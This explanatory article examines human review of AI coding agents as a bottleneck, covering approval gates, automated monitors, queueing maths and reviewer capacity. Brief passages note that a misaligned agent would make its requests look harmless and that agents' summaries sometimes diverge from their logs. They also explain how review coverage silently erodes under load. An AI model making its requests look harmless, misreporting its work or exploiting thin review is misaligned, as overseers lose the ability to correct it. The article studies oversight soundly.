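# Human review as a bottleneck when many fast AI agents run in parallel

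## Approval gates and the AI agents that wait at them

In human review of AI agents, a person looks at what an agent proposes to do or has produced, and accepts or rejects it. Many organisations that use agents require this. One person can easily review the work of one agent, but review becomes harder when that person is responsible for ten or a hundred, all working quickly at the same time and each stopping now and then for a decision. At some volume, review limits how much work gets done, unless people rush it or remove it.

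An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a command line or a browser. Unlike a simple chatbot, which stops after answering a question, an agent fixing a bug will search the files, run the program, change some code and run it again until the bug is gone or the agent gets stuck. An agent instance is one running copy of an agent, with its own task and its own record of the work so far. A developer can have several instances open at once, all running on the same model, and in ordinary speech people call each of them an agent too.

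An approval gate is a point where an agent's action or output waits until a person accepts or rejects it. A review request is one item waiting there, such as a command, a plan, a code change or a research result.

### One bug, several gates

Suppose a developer at an online shop asks a coding agent to find out why some customers pay tax twice and fix it. Two products show where a person may get involved: Anthropic's Claude Code, which works in the developer's own terminal or editor, and Copilot, the agent from GitHub, Microsoft's code-hosting service.

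Anthropic's documentation of permission modes describes a Manual mode in which Claude Code stops before most actions that edit files, run shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) or reach the network. The developer sees each proposed action and allows or refuses it, but she learns little from it. For example, the command that starts the tests looks the same whether or not the agent has understood the bug.

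The developer learns more from a plan. In plan mode, Claude Code explores the project and writes down what it intends to change. It normally leaves the source code alone until she approves. She can approve the plan and let the work run, approve it but check every edit by hand, or send it back with comments. If the agent has blamed the price display for a bug that is actually in the invoices, she can catch the mistake in a minute or so, before it spreads through a dozen files. She can also choose a looser mode, in which the agent edits files in its working folder without asking and she reviews the changes later.

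The next gate is the pull request, a set of code changes submitted for review before it is merged into the main code. Microsoft's *Agent execution limits and protections*, a training unit on Copilot, explains that the agent works on a separate branch, a parallel line of the code, and that a person decides whether its changes should become a pull request. GitHub's *Review output from Copilot* tells the developer to check the pull request thoroughly before merging it. If the project requires approvals, her own approval does not count and another reviewer has to give one, so the tax bug takes up two people's time.

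A smaller gate in the same place controls the automated workflows that many projects use to build and test each new change. By default, when Copilot adds code to a pull request, these workflows do not start until someone inspects the changes and presses a button. GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026) explains that the gate exists because workflows may have access to secrets such as login tokens. It also concedes that the wait delays finding out whether the tests pass. Since March 2026, GitHub has let administrators remove this gate.

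Finally, an auditor could check the session log a month after the merge to see what the agent ran, what it changed and what the two reviewers approved.

### Before the action and after it

Requiring approval before an agent acts lets a reviewer stop mistakes that can't be corrected afterwards, such as publishing a customer list on a public website. But that piece of work stops until the reviewer responds, so if the developer who must approve it is at lunch, it waits until she returns. Reviewing actions afterwards avoids this delay, but errors take effect immediately, and colleagues or other agents may build on them before anyone checks.

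A blocking gate also requires more reading than an audit. Someone has to answer every item at a gate, even the trivial ones, whereas an auditor can read one session in fifty and still learn something about the other forty-nine. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) lists both methods among its oversight tools. Its gate requires explicit verification before the agent goes down a consequential path, and may offer the person several options instead of the usual single one to accept or refuse. Its audits re-examine past decisions and compare the agent's summary of its work with the raw log of its actions, because the two sometimes don't match.

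Whether a review comes "before" or "after" depends on the effect in question. The colleague who reads the pull request sees the tax fix after the agent has written it but before it has processed any customer's invoice. GitHub keeps the agent on a branch, where its edits are harmless for now, and puts the gate before the merge, which is the step that reaches customers. This works only as long as unfinished work has no effects of its own. Running unread code with access to a project's secrets could leak them before anyone reads the pull request, so the workflows have a separate gate.

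Mitchell and colleagues go further and argue that reviewing outputs alone cannot reliably catch agents' errors, so people need to supervise agents while they run. This seems right for side effects, because a list of code changes doesn't show whether the agent uploaded a file while it was working. The argument is weaker for the code itself, because the pull request contains everything that will be merged, and a reviewer with enough time and knowledge has at least a chance of finding the fault there.

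Large operations check agents' actions both before and after they run. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* (2026), an automated monitor at Anthropic screens every action of the company's research and engineering agents before it runs. A separate system analyses the records afterwards, and people receive only a few of the cases it ranks highest.

### What the reviewer is there for

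The obvious purpose of an approval gate is to catch errors. For example, an agent may have fixed the tax on domestic orders but broken it on exports. Testing an agent before release cannot fully replace this review. Mitchell and colleagues point out that developers design agents to work without step-by-step instructions, so nobody can list in advance every sequence of actions an agent might take.

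An agent that misunderstands an instruction can still produce code that runs and passes its tests. For example, a developer might ask an agent to fix a double charge, and the agent might lower the listed prices until the totals come out right. To notice the mistake, a reviewer has to know what the developer meant, so the reviewer often has to be the developer herself or someone who works closely with her. Hiring more reviewers from outside the team would do little to catch such mistakes.

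Review also keeps someone responsible, because an approval records who made the decision. The law sometimes requires human oversight. Under the EU AI Act, for example, people must be able to override or disregard the output of high-risk systems. GitHub's rule against counting the requester's own approval also helps with accountability, since the requester has some interest in seeing the work merged. Mitchell and colleagues recommend the same separation for oversight in general. They also trace the phrase "human in the loop" to several older fields. In aviation the human was there to prevent accidents, in autonomous weapons to authorise the consequential act, and in machine learning to supply feedback that improves the system. A person using an agent may now have all of these jobs, in addition to the work she wanted the agent's help with.

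Reading the code also keeps people informed about how it works. When a checkout system fails at two in the morning, somebody has to know how it calculates tax. A team that has merged six months of agent-written code without reading it may own working software that no one on the team can explain.

An automated reviewer might catch more errors than a tired engineer but serve the other purposes worse, leaving nobody informed or clearly answerable. Claude Code's auto mode already uses a classifier, a second AI model that screens actions, in the user's place. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, published when the feature was introduced in March 2026, explained that the default at the time required approval for every file write and shell command, so a user could not start a large task and walk away. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that auto mode would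 be the default for new sessions on individual and team plans from August, and the current documentation lists it as the built-in starting mode for terminal sessions on every plan.

People still do some of the review under this arrangement. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in one session, Claude Code goes back to manual approvals. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. At Adobe, one of the customers Anthropic describes, agents build and check web pages in auto mode, and engineers review the finished pull requests.

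Approval of pull requests has also begun to shift from people to AI. GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) describes a new setting that lets Copilot's approval count towards the number a project requires. The setting is off by default, and new changes to the code cancel Copilot's approval just as they would cancel a person's.

### Intent alignment and the price of a question

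Approval gates also matter to intent alignment, a long-standing aim of AI safety research. An intent-aligned AI tries to do what its principals, the people it works for, want it to do. Alignment researcher Paul Christiano used the term in this sense in an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021). His earlier essay, *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (2018), restricts alignment to motives and excludes knowledge and ability. In his example, an assistant buys apples because it believes its principal likes them, when the principal actually prefers oranges. The assistant is aligned by Christiano's definition, even though it made a mistake.

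An aligned agent needs review too, because it can be wrong about the world or about its instructions. An approval gate also protects against an agent with bad motives, since no command runs until a person accepts it. Christiano distinguishes alignment from the "control problem", which is coping with an AI whose preferences may differ from its operator's, and a gate is of some help with both. The protection depends on how carefully the reviewer reads each request, though, and an agent working against its principals would have a reason to make its requests look harmless.

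At an approval gate, the agent must ask because someone decided so beforehand. An aligned agent should also ask unprompted when the answer is worth having. Christiano says it would weigh factors such as how important the decision is to the principal, how confident it is in its current guess, and "how annoying it would be to ask". He allows that it may also misjudge when to ask, for instance by failing to see that the principal would have welcomed an interruption.

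Each question an agent asks becomes more disruptive as the number of agents grows. A simple question from one assistant takes half a minute of its principal's time. If two hundred instances work for the same principal, each question also delays the others' questions, and a single instance can't see the queue unless someone builds a way for it to. An agent that accounted for both the principal's time and these delays would ask less and guess more. Some of those guesses will be wrong, and the principal will find out late or never.

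Anthropic's auto mode already leans towards guessing over asking. It removes routine prompts and nudges Claude to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions, although Claude still asks when the user's instructions explicitly rely on it. One advantage of a fixed gate over questions the agent chooses to ask is that the gate works even when the agent is mistaken but too confident to check.

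### Copies and reviewers

Although computing power costs money and can run short, a company can add agents far faster than it can add staff to review their work. A developer can add an agent by opening another session, or a running agent can start a helper of its own. This takes minutes at most, and the new agent can work through the night. Soni reported for Reuters in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* that about 30,000 agents were at work on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August 2026. People could not approve each command manually at that scale.

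Hiring a reviewer takes weeks or months, and she then has to learn the code well enough to judge a change to it. Her reading speed stays about the same from year to year, and she has other duties and limited working hours. Mitchell and colleagues describe users who face a mass of intermediate actions and outputs that agents generate faster than anyone can meaningfully review. A company that makes its agents wait for human review gives up speed or output to keep a safeguard that rivals may omit.

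Moving the approval gate to the end of the task gives people fewer but larger requests to review. Anthropic reports that Nuro, a company that develops self-driving vehicles, runs research agents overnight in auto mode and has finished pull requests ready for review by morning. Its engineers can review them during the day, and the technology doesn't require the agents to wait until the engineers have finished.

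## The arithmetic of a review queue

A few quantities determine whether engineers can review in a day what their agents produced overnight. The arrival rate is the number of review requests that come in per hour. The review rate is the number that one reviewer can properly judge per hour. The team's capacity is the review rate multiplied by the number of reviewers, and utilisation is the arrival rate divided by capacity. If eight requests an hour reach a single reviewer who can judge ten, utilisation is 80%.

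The backlog is the number of requests that nobody has answered yet, and coverage is the share of requests that a person looks at. When utilisation is below 1, a team can look at every request, although some will wait. At 1 or above, the backlog grows without limit unless people skip or rush requests, or the agents send fewer.

### Delay before overload

Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, has a simple rule that links the backlog to the delay. Little's law states that

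average number of open requests = arrival rate × average time to clear a request

where the time to clear a request runs from its arrival to the reviewer's decision. If eight requests arrive per hour and each takes half an hour to clear, four are open at a typical moment. Little (2011), in *Little’s Law as Viewed on Its 50th Anniversary*, looks back on the proof he published in 1961 and on the law's practical uses since. It hardly matters how the requests arrive or in what order people answer them. Little also argues that the law is numerically exact over a finite period of observation, so a manager can apply it to last week's log.

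Predicting the delay from the arrival rate and the review rate takes stronger assumptions. The simplest model has one reviewer who takes requests in order. Requests arrive at random and independently of one another, and review times vary randomly too, with many short reviews and a few long ones. The average time to clear a request, W, is then

W = 1 / (review rate − arrival rate)

For a reviewer who handles ten requests an hour, this gives:

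| Utilisation | Requests arriving per hour | Average time to clear a request | Average number open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 12 minutes | 1 |
| 80% | 8 | 30 minutes | 4 |
| 90% | 9 | 1 hour | 9 |
| 95% | 9.5 | 2 hours | 19 |
| 99% | 9.9 | 10 hours | 99 |

Going from 80% to 99% adds less than a quarter to the reviewer's workload but makes the delay twenty times longer. The reason is that she can't save up idle time. If nothing arrives between two and half past, she loses that half hour, and it is no help when six requests come in at four o'clock. A reviewer with plenty of slack soon recovers from a busy spell, whereas one at 99% has almost no spare time to recover in. (These are long-run averages, and near 99% a queue can take months to settle.)

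In overload there is no long-run average, because the backlog keeps rising:

growth in backlog = (arrival rate − capacity) × hours worked

At 12 requests an hour, the same reviewer falls behind by two an hour. After a week of six-hour days she has 60 requests open, a full day's work. If arrivals then drop back to eight an hour, she needs another week to catch up.

### How agents break the assumptions

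Agents often send requests in bursts. When a developer starts forty similar tasks together, most of them may reach their first approval gate at about the same time. If a shared test server fails, every agent that needs it may stop and ask for help at once.

Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, model human review of AI output as a queue and point to an approximation for bursty arrivals by the mathematician John Kingman:

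average wait ≈ utilisation / (1 − utilisation) × (arrival variability + review variability) / 2 × average review time

The wait here is the time before the reviewer picks up the request. Variability is the variance divided by the square of the mean, and in the simple model above it equals 1 for both the gaps between arrivals and the review times. At 80% utilisation and six minutes a review, the wait is therefore 24 minutes, or 30 including the review. If requests come in clumps, so that the standard deviation of the gaps between them is twice the average gap, arrival variability rises to 4 and the wait to an hour, although the reviewer has no more work than before. Bursts lengthen the delays that occur before overload, but they don't change the point at which overload begins.

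Variation in review times matters in the same way. If every review took exactly six minutes, the average wait with random arrivals would be 12 minutes instead of 24. AI output may make review times more variable, with many quick reviews and a few very long ones. Bartolucci and Vivo compare tasks that people do by hand, at about an hour each, with tasks that an AI drafts and people check. Checking takes half an hour, but in 15% of cases an error slips through and comes back later as repair work, which raises the average to 0.85 hours. The AI route takes less time on average but can still produce a longer queue, because an occasional long repair delays everything behind it. At 0.5 tasks an hour, their formula gives an average wait of 33 minutes for manual work and about 42 for AI drafts. Above roughly 0.76 tasks an hour, the AI route has the shorter wait because the manual team is close to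 overload and the time saved on each task matters more.

Those figures are illustrative, so a company would have to log its own repairs to know whether it is above or below the threshold. Bartolucci and Vivo warn that the log must include repairs done by customers or other teams. Otherwise it understates how much repair AI drafts need.

Rejected work also returns to the queue. If the reviewer rejects a fifth of what she reads and the agents resubmit all of it, eight new requests an hour become ten reviews an hour, because some resubmissions are rejected too. If ten reviews an hour is the most she can do, she is already at her limit, although counting only new requests would put her at 80% of capacity.

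A blocking gate helps the reviewer by breaking the independence assumption. An agent waiting for an answer raises no further requests, so a hundred agents can never have more than a hundred requests open. The queue stops growing and the agents sit idle. This limit may not last, since a developer who sees idle agents can start more of them or bypass the gate. Bartolucci and Vivo leave such reactions out of their model but expect them to matter, because long waits can drive requests away or lead people to ask twice.

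The single-reviewer formula overestimates delays when reviewers share a queue, because whoever is free takes the next request. With two reviewers at 80% utilisation, the average time to clear a request falls from 30 minutes to about 17, but at 99% it is still about five hours. Sharing also requires that either reviewer can judge any request, and often they can't when the review depends on knowing what a particular developer meant.

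### A thousand agents and twenty reviewers

Consider a company that runs 1,000 agents. Each raises a review request every 30 minutes, day and night, which makes 48 a day per agent and 48,000 in all. The company has twenty reviewers who each spend six hours a day on review and need six minutes to judge a request properly. Each gets through 60 a day, so the team gets through 1,200. (Six minutes is a round number for the sake of the arithmetic; real review times vary a great deal.)

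Utilisation is 40, or 4,000%. If the reviewers keep taking six minutes per request, coverage is 2.5% and the other 46,800 requests go unread. If the company saves those requests for later, the team would need 39 days to review one day's backlog.

The company might require a person to sign every request, and its records would then show 100% coverage. But the reviewers have 432,000 seconds a day between them, or 9 seconds per request. A person can read a short command in that time, but can't work out whether a change to the tax code has broken exports.

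Suppose that 1% of the requests, or 480 a day, contain a serious error. Reviewers who carefully read a random 1,200 requests will find about 12 of these errors and miss about 468. If the company doubles its agents, the reviewers will still find about 12 a day but miss about 948, and a manager watching the number of errors found would see no change. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026), a theoretical paper on fields such as patent examination and academic peer review, makes the general point that institutions respond to the errors they detect, which are a poor guide to the ones they miss.

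Twenty reviewers could give every request its six minutes if the company ran only 25 agents. Even then, there would be long delays if all the reviewers worked the same six hours. The agents raise 50 requests an hour, so 900 build up in the 18 hours between shifts, and the team needs the whole shift to clear them along with the new ones. The backlog averages 450 over the day, so by Little's law a request takes nine hours on average to clear.

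### The ways out of overload

A team keeps up with its agents only if

agents × requests per agent × coverage × time per review ≤ reviewers × hours worked

and whatever exceeds the right-hand side joins the backlog. In the example, the left side is 4,800 hours a day and the right side is 120. The company can close the gap only by changing one of these quantities or by letting the backlog grow. The table gives the change needed if the company relies on one way out alone.

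| Way out | What it takes for 1,000 agents and 20 reviewers |
|---|---|
| Fewer requests | Each agent asks every 20 hours instead of every 30 minutes |
| Faster review | Reviewers spend 9 seconds on each request |
| More reviewers | The company employs 800 |
| Slower agents | Each agent works 36 minutes a day and waits the rest of the time |
| Lower coverage | People look at 2.5% of requests |
| A growing backlog | Another 46,800 requests go unanswered every day |

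This table should also include automated checking. When software settles a request, that can count either as one fewer request reaching a person or as lower coverage.

A company can also combine several changes. If agents ask a fifth as often, reviews take half as long, the company doubles its reviewers and people review only half the requests, the 40-fold gap closes exactly. The company would still want some spare capacity, because utilisation would then be 1.

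Bundling reduces the number of requests, but it saves time only if a bundle is quicker to read than its parts. A pull request with forty changes that takes four hours to review saves no time over forty six-minute reviews. More reliable agents do save time, because they need fewer checks. Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, works out how often a person must check an agent whose steps each succeed with a fixed probability. At 99% per step, the agent completes a 100-step task without an error only about 37% of the time. A person has to check every 22 steps for each stretch to have at least an 80% chance of being error-free. At 99.9% per step, the same formula allows 223 steps. A tenfold cut in errors therefore makes the interval about ten times longer, which seems a good result, although Liang stresses how slowly the need for checks falls as agents improve. The company loses this gain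 if it responds by giving the agents ten times as much work.

Some evidence suggests that reviewers do worse work when they have less time for each item. Naito cites research on patent examiners, who get fewer hours for each application when they are promoted. After a promotion, they searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were less likely to be valid.

Hiring 800 reviewers would mean almost one for every agent, and 1,120 would be needed if reviewers take weekends off and agents don't. Hiring may also delay overload by less than it appears to. In Naito's model, the reviewing load grows by a fixed percentage each year. At 30% a year, with staffing otherwise constant, doubling the number of reviewers delays overload by 2.6 years, and even a permanent 95% cut in the load delays it by only 11.4 years. Slowing the growth helps more, since halving a moderate growth rate roughly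 doubles the time left. Naito has not calibrated the model to data, and it concerns fields where anyone may submit work. A company, by contrast, decides how many agents it runs, so it can stop the growth if it accepts less output.

Slowing the agents is the only way to keep every review at full length without hiring anybody. A blocking gate does this automatically. The reviewers answer 1,200 requests a day, so each of the 1,000 agents completes an average of 1.2 half-hour stretches of work a day and spends more than 23 hours waiting. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for organisations that deploy agents, recommends that the organisation set in advance the largest load a reviewer can sustain. If requests exceed it, the system must introduce delays, pause low-priority agents or add reviewers. An organisation following this rule couldn't handle the excess by letting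 its reviewers speed up.

Coverage may fall even if nobody decides to reduce it. Bartolucci and Vivo model a reviewer who glances at each draft, estimates the chance that it contains an error and reads it properly only if that chance is above some threshold. Time spent on one draft delays all the others, so the sensible threshold rises as the queue gets longer. In one worked case, with invented parameters, risky drafts become more common and the threshold rises from about 11% to about 33%. The reviewer would then pass a draft with a one-in-four chance of being wrong without reading it properly, even though more of the drafts are now wrong. In the model, the higher threshold is still her best choice because it minimises the combined harm from errors and delay.

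### The limit on total speed

Even when a reviewer is available immediately, review limits how much time a faster agent can save on a job, because speeding up one part of the job can save at most the time that part took. This limit is known as Amdahl's law, after the computer architect Gene Amdahl, who made the argument in 1967 about programs running on several processors.

Take a ten-hour job with nine hours of agent work and one hour of human review. If the agent becomes 50 times faster, its nine hours shrink to about 11 minutes. The review still takes an hour, so the job takes 1.18 hours and is about 8.5 times faster overall. The general formula is

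total speed-up = 1 / (review share + agent share / agent speed-up)

or in this case 1 / (0.1 + 0.9/50). An agent that finished instantly would still leave the hour of review, so no agent, however fast, can make this job more than ten times faster. Going from 50 times to 1,000 times saves only another ten minutes. Cutting the review to half an hour saves thirty, and brings the total speed-up to nearly 15.

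Queueing tightens the limit. Suppose the reviewer is busy 80% of the time with reviews that average an hour. By the single-reviewer formula, each review takes five hours to clear, including the wait. The ten-hour job then takes a little over five hours, so an agent 50 times faster makes the work only about twice as fast. At 95% utilisation, each review takes 20 hours to clear, and the job takes twice as long as it did with the slow agent and a free reviewer. Faster agents tend to increase utilisation because each submits its next request sooner.

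Actual speed-ups may fall well short of the ceiling set by Amdahl's law. In *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026), researchers timed teams of AI agents on tasks divided among them in advance. Extra agents barely sped up tasks whose steps depended heavily on one another. Even on highly parallel tasks, the gain was significantly below what Amdahl's law allows. These losses arose within the agents' own work, so any time at an approval gate would add to them. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) applies the law to organisations and reports that human code review became a new bottleneck at the company as it produced more code.

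One objection is that Amdahl's law assumes a job of fixed size. The computer scientist John Gustafson pointed out in 1988 that people with more computing power usually take on bigger problems. A company with fast agents might likewise do far more work in the same ten hours, instead of finishing the same job in one hour. This avoids the limit only if review time stays fixed as the work grows. At an approval gate, more work normally brings more requests. A reviewer who has six hours a day and spends an hour on each review can clear at most six jobs a day, however many the agents finish.

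In Liang's model, the human effort of specifying, checking and correcting work grows in proportion to the size of the task. Better agents reduce the effort per decision, which fell from 0.84 units to 0.36 in a simulation where 30% of decisions were new to the agent. Even so, twice the work still takes about twice the effort. Liang acknowledges that this proportionality follows from the model's assumptions. The proportionality could fail where a machine can check the result, or where one human decision settles many later ones, as when a developer corrects an agent's plan before the work starts.

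## How much human attention is available

The thousand-agent company's twenty reviewers and their six-hour days were hypothetical. The most detailed measurements of a real workforce come from Anthropic, whose staff use the company's own agents in almost every department. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) report in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August 2026, interactive agents (those that an employee directs and answers, rather than those that run by themselves) worked six hours for every hour that employees worked. In research, the ratio was 19 to 1, according to Financial Express' *From AI agents to IPO ambitions*.

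If the employees had spent the whole month attending only to these agents, they would have had ten minutes for each hour of agent work, or about three minutes in research. In practice they had less. *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), published in Fortune, reports that the median employee spends 20% more time in meetings than a year ago. Part of the increase comes from the company's growth, but meeting time also rose by 16% among technical staff who manage nobody.

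Anthropic is an extreme case. It makes the agents, and one employee described an "eternal pressure" to use Claude for everything. According to NDTV's *Entry-Level Tech Hiring Is Slowing At Anthropic. Its Report Explains Why*, Wilmers and colleagues caution that much of what the company does can't be copied across the economy. The ratios are best read as an early sign of what heavy users of agents may face.

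### Agents that wait

Agents at Anthropic are idle for most of a session. About 80% of the elapsed time in interactive sessions goes on waiting for human input, so in a ten-hour session the agent works for two hours and waits for eight. By Amdahl's law, the largest possible gain per session from removing the wait is

1 / (1 − waiting share) = 1 / (1 − 0.8) = 5

The actual gain would be smaller, because a person needs time to read a request before answering it, and faster sessions would also raise utilisation.

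The 80% figure probably overstates how much a shortage of attention holds the company back. An agent that stops at 7 p.m. may wait fourteen hours for its user to return, and few managers would want the user to stay up to shorten that wait. People can also leave a session open on purpose so that an agent already familiar with some code is available for later questions. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* explains that agents pause for instructions, decisions and feedback as well as approvals, so only part of the waiting is for review.

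Idle agents are also not necessarily a problem. Software engineer Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, points out that Wilmers and colleagues don't discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. An engineer who leaves nine agents waiting while she works out the right design for the tenth may be using her time well. The waiting share also doesn't measure the quality of review, since a careless approval ends a wait just as a careful one does.

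### The time it takes to read everything

Wilmers and colleagues also estimated how long an employee would need to read everything her agents write in interactive sessions. The estimates by department, as Hochstein and Financial Express give them, are:

| Department | Hours needed to read one week's output |
|---|---|
| Marketing and communications | 12 |
| Legal, policy and trust | 26 |
| Sales | 35 |
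| Finance and accounting | 43 |
| Engineering and research | 424 |

For non-technical staff as a whole, the figure is half the working week. Infobae's *Anthropic redujo a la mitad la contratación de empleados jóvenes* (2026) puts it at just over half a day a week, but that can't be right, because even the department with the lowest figure needs 12 hours a week.

The engineering figure is larger than the 168 hours in a week. It assumes 0.75 words per token (a token is a short piece of text, the unit in which language models read and write), which gives about 6.4 million words per person per week, and a reading speed of 250 words a minute. An engineer who did nothing but read for 40 hours would get through 9% of those words. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users in general spend an average of 20 hours a week in the tool. An engineer who spent all of that time reading would get through less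 than 5%.

Nobody needs to read all of the agents' output, because much of it, such as progress notes and code they later replace, soon stops mattering. A reviewer mostly cares about the final change and the actions that had side effects. But even if an engineer could safely skip nine tenths of the output, reading the rest would take 42 hours a week.

Employees have responded by spending more effort on managing agents, which Wilmers and colleagues call "meta-work". It rose from 10% of interactive sessions in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026, and Hochstein gives 29% for infrastructure teams, the highest of any group. These percentages are shares of sessions, so they can't be converted directly into hours. Examples of meta-work include writing specifications for runs with several agents, giving agents performance reviews, and using an agent to sort the requests that other agents send. Meta-work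 takes attention, but it may save some later if the sorting is good enough that people can ignore what it filters out.

### How fast a person can review code

Reading 250 words a minute is reasonable for ordinary prose, but people check code much more slowly. The best-known evidence comes from Jason Cohen's *Best Kept Secrets of Peer Code Review* (2006). Cohen's company, SmartBear, sold code review software, and for ten months it collected data from about 50 developers using the software on one product at Cisco. The data covered 2,500 reviews of 3.2 million lines of code.

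Cohen compared the developers' reading speed with the defects they recorded per thousand lines. When they read faster than about 450 lines an hour, they found fewer defects than average in 87% of cases. SmartBear advised staying below 300 to 500 lines an hour and stopping after about an hour, because reviewers get tired.

Developers in the Cisco study chose their own reading speed. Some may have read quickly because the code was simple and had few defects, in which case their speed did no harm. Chris Kemerer and Mark Paulk addressed part of this problem in *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality* (2009), which analysed 617 programs by developers who logged their own time and defects and reviewed their own work. After allowing for differences in the developers' ability, they still found that faster reviews removed a smaller share of the defects. Developers who reviewed 200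 lines an hour or less caught more than half of the defects in their code, but still missed many.

Both studies are from long before agents wrote code. A person reviewing an agent's change may need to go even more slowly, because she has to work out what each part is for, which a developer checking her own program already knows. Better tools could speed her up, for instance by showing which parts of the system a change affects. A rate of 300 lines an hour is a fair starting point for planning, but it is not fixed.

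At that speed, a reviewer in the thousand-agent company could read 30 lines in the six minutes she had, but less than one line in the nine seconds she had when every request needed her signature. She could read 1,800 lines in a six-hour day if she could concentrate for that long, but SmartBear's advice suggests she can't.

### How many agents one person can supervise

Engineers who work on robots and drones have studied a similar problem for more than twenty years. They use the term fan-out for the number of machines that one operator can supervise at once. Jacob Crandall, Michael Goodrich and colleagues, in *Validating Human-Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments* (2005), calculated it from two durations. The neglect time is how long a machine can run usefully without attention, and the interaction time is how long the operator needs to set it going again. Then

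fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

Suppose an agent works for 30 minutes before it needs a decision and the decision takes six minutes. While one agent works, its supervisor has time to make decisions for five others, so she can keep 30 / 6 + 1 = 6 agents running. At this rate, the thousand-agent company's twenty reviewers could supervise 120 agents during their shift.

Measurements of neglect time exist for Claude Code. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes a study by Anthropic in which the agent typically ran for about 45 seconds before it stopped, while the longest stretches lasted more than 45 minutes. The interaction times in this table are assumptions:

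| Agent runs alone for | Person spends | Fan-out |
|---|---|---|
| 45 seconds | 30 seconds | 2.5 |
| 30 minutes | 6 minutes | 6 |
| 45 minutes | 6 minutes | 8.5 |
| 45 minutes | 30 minutes | 2.5 |

In the last row, the agent runs sixty times longer than in the first, but its supervisor can't handle any more agents than in the first. An agent that works for 45 minutes usually produces more than one that works for 45 seconds, and here the review also takes sixty times longer. Agents that work longer on their own therefore raise fan-out only if review time grows more slowly than run time. This is more plausible for a web page that the reviewer can look at than for a change to the tax code.

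The formula also has no term for review quality. If the supervisor cuts her time from six minutes to three, fan-out rises from 6 to 11, whether she used a better tool or skipped half of the change.

Mary Cummings and Paul Mitchell showed that the simple formula is too optimistic, in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (2008). A drone may need attention some time before it gets any, because the operator is busy with another drone, needs a moment to remember what this one was doing, or hasn't noticed that it needs her. They added this delay to the formula:

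fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

If each request waits four minutes, the fan-out drops from 6 to 30 / 10 + 1 = 4. In Cummings and Mitchell's simulation, waiting times cut the predicted number of drones one operator could control by up to 67%, mainly because operators lost track of the situation. Even in a highly automated set-up, where the operator stepped in only for exceptions, the number fell by 36%.

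Supervisors of AI agents lose track in a similar way. Hochstein quotes an Anthropic engineer who compared the agents to children, with one who wants a juice box opened demanding help as urgently as another who has cut a finger. If every request looks equally urgent, the engineer has to open each one to see which matters, and then recall what that agent was working on.

Waiting does less harm to an AI agent than to a drone, which uses up fuel as it circles. A developer can therefore open far more sessions than she can supervise and let most of them wait, but she won't get more work done. If the supervisor with a fan-out of 6 opens 25 sessions and spends six minutes on each, she needs 150 minutes to get round them all. Each agent works for 30 of those minutes and spends the other 120, or 80% of the time, waiting or under review. On average five agents are working at any moment, the same number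 as with six sessions.

Something like this may account for part of the 80% that Wilmers and colleagues measured. If so, the waiting share would rise whenever employees opened more sessions, even if their attention was no scarcer. The number of agents actively working per person would be a better guide to whether attention is the limit.

### What limits the supply of reviewers

Hiring is the obvious way to get more review, and Anthropic's headcount grew more than fivefold between the end of 2024 and September 2026, according to share-offering documents summarised in Rai's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*. Over roughly the same period, the daily volume of code per engineer rose to more than 45 times its 2024 average.

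Because the second figure is per engineer, it already accounts for hiring. New engineers can review code, but their agents also produce more of it, so code per potential reviewer still rose more than 45-fold. Volume is a crude measure, since a thousand lines of routine test code need less thought than ten lines that handle payments. Even so, a company whose engineers all run agents can't end the shortage by hiring unless some of the new staff mainly review code or it limits how much each engineer's agents produce.

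Existing staff don't seem to have much time to spare either. Transformer's *AI power users can't stop grinding* reports that researchers at Berkeley's business school spent eight months observing about 200 employees at an American technology company. Their preliminary finding was that AI tools made work more intense. Employees took on tasks outside their old jobs, and engineers had to clean up code that colleagues in other roles had produced with AI.

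A company may instead try to get more reviews out of each expert. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) draws on interviews at 58 companies that use Claude. One of them wanted an automated approval process to double the output of its expert reviewers, according to Under30CEO's *AI Adoption Is Driving Output, Not Layoffs, Anthropic Study Finds*. The reviewers resisted, and the company's leaders considered offering them gift cards to comply. This is a single case reported secondhand, but it suggests that reviewers' willingness, as well as their speed, can limit how much review is available.

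In the long run, the supply of expert reviewers depends on how many beginners enter the field. At Anthropic, juniors fell from 21% of technical staff in early 2025 to 14%, and from 27% of new technical hires to 9%. In a company survey in April 2026, about a third of managers in machine learning and a fifth of those in software engineering said they were hiring less because of AI. Engineering teams found that Claude could take over much of the coding and bug-finding that juniors used to do.

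Hochstein objects that if the industry stops hiring juniors, it will eventually run out of senior engineers with the judgment to check what agents produce. The argument is sound for the industry as a whole, though a single company can avoid the problem for years by hiring experienced people from other companies. The drop in Anthropic's share of juniors is less alarming than it looks. NDTV notes that the company tripled in size in a year and that technical hiring kept growing. If the technical staff only doubled while the junior share fell from 21% to 14%, the number of juniors still rose by a third.

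Other companies also appear to be hiring more slowly, but the evidence isn't specific to beginners. About two thirds of the companies in *Working with AI* said AI had led them to hire fewer people than they otherwise would have, while ten hired more because of it. The researchers chose the companies for variety, so these proportions may not hold elsewhere.

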